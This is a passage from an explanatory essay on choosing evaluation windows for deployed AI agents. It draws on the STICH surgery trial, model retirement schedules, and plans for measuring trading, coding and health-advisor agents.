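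Checkpoints need to allow for early losses. The doctors expected some early deaths from surgery, and they would have missed its later benefit if a rule had stopped the trial as soon as the surgery group fell behind. A rule that removed any agent $5,000 behind its baseline would remove agent B in month 3. A better rule stops the trial if the loss is much larger than expected from the payoff curve the evaluator wrote down in advance, or if the harm is too serious to accept.

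### When the model changes before the window closes

A late result may also be about a choice that nobody faces any more. *Medical therapy and outcomes in REVIVED-BCIS2 and STICHES* (Ryan, Petrie and colleagues, 2025) compared the STICH patients, who joined between 2002 and 2007, with patients in a British trial that began in 2013. In a matched comparison, the British trial's patients on medicines alone died or went into hospital with heart failure at about 62% of the rate of the STICH patients assigned to surgery. Patients weren't randomly assigned between the two trials, so better medicines may explain only part of the gap. Still, the ten-year STICH result can't show how much surgery would add to today's treatment.

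AI models go out of date much faster. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*) and released its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). A one-year trial that started with GPT-6 Astra on its first day would have had 290 days left when the newer model came out.

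A company can often keep using an older model for a while, but not indefinitely. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 30 November 2026 as the retirement date of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's version number is dated 29 September 2025, so it will have been available for about 14 months, and developers had two months' notice of its retirement. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 after about 13 months, but plans to keep the newer Haiku 5.5 until at least October 2027. A company could have completed a one-year window with either Sonnet model only by adopting it almost immediately. Anthropic acknowledges in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that retiring models limits research. It has committed to preserving their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but that doesn't give customers continued access.

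The evaluator can keep tracking a model's decisions after the model is no longer in use. This works well for supplier contracts, which stay in force regardless of which model signed them. The company labels each contract with the model that signed it and follows every contract for the same 12 months. The results come too late to decide whether to use that model, but they can improve the payoff curve for the next trial and show whether an AI judge's early forecasts were right.

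Tracking is harder when the successor takes over the same business. If a new model replaces agent B after month 4, the monthly accounts show a loss of $8,000 under B and a gain of $2,000 a month under its successor, although B's spending on repairs may have produced much of that gain. A successor to agent A would take over the broken machines and be blamed for them.

The other option is to evaluate the wider system, which includes the instructions, the tools, the spending limits, the people who approve large orders and the policy for upgrading the model. The company compares branches that use this system with branches under human managers, and the window can span several upgrades. This fits the owner's decision better, because the owner is usually choosing whether to let AI do the purchasing at all, and expects the model to change.

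But a system's average can hide a bad upgrade. Suppose a company uses four models for three months each. Each of the first three earns $1,000 a month more than managers would, and the newest earns $1,000 a month less. The system finishes the year $6,000 ahead of managers, even though its current model is doing worse than they would. Labelling decisions by model helps reveal the decline. The company can also keep a few randomly chosen branches on the old model after each upgrade, while that model is still available.

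Most companies should therefore mainly evaluate the system. Tracking each model's decisions is still worthwhile when those decisions stay in effect after the model is no longer in use.

### A trading agent, a coding agent and a health advisor

For a trading agent, the outcome is its return after fees, minus the return of a portfolio with the same market exposure. If it holds each position for a few days, nearly all of a decision's effect arrives within those days, so truncation error is small. The main difficulty is noise, because even a skilled agent may need many years of returns to rule out luck, and no current model will last that long. The evaluator could check fees and breaches of risk limits after one month, since these don't need a long record, and treat the first year's return as weak evidence about the whole system. Quick tests can't replace a long record of returns. In OpenAI's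 *GPT-6 Astra*, an employee of the trading firm Jane Street reports a clear improvement on tests of trading intuition, but those tests don't measure how much money the model would make.

An evaluator should judge a coding agent on the total hours that people and AI spend building, fixing and changing the software. A one-month window would be far too short, because projects that adopted the code editor Cursor still had more complicated code long after the extra speed had faded. If a company can assign dozens of projects by lottery, it can keep noise and baseline error low enough for a window of a year or more. It should assign whole projects rather than single tasks, because messy code from one task can slow down the next. The company could check test results on the first day, faults after a month and hours spent on changes after six months. It should also record which model does the later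 maintenance, since messy code may take less time to fix with a better model.

For a health advisor for people with high blood pressure, the outcomes that matter are strokes, heart attacks and deaths, which may take years to appear. Blood pressure can serve as a surrogate in the meantime. A reasonable plan is to randomly assign people to the advisor or to their usual care, then check after 30 days for serious harm, such as people stopping a medicine they need. The evaluator would measure blood pressure at three months but use the 12-month reading as the main result, because people may stop following advice after a promising start. Medical records could then show strokes and deaths over five years. The trial would need far more people than STICH to detect a difference in deaths, because its participants would be much healthier. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4% on HealthBench Professional,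 up from 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that test grades the model's answers, so its evaluation window ends before any patient acts on them.
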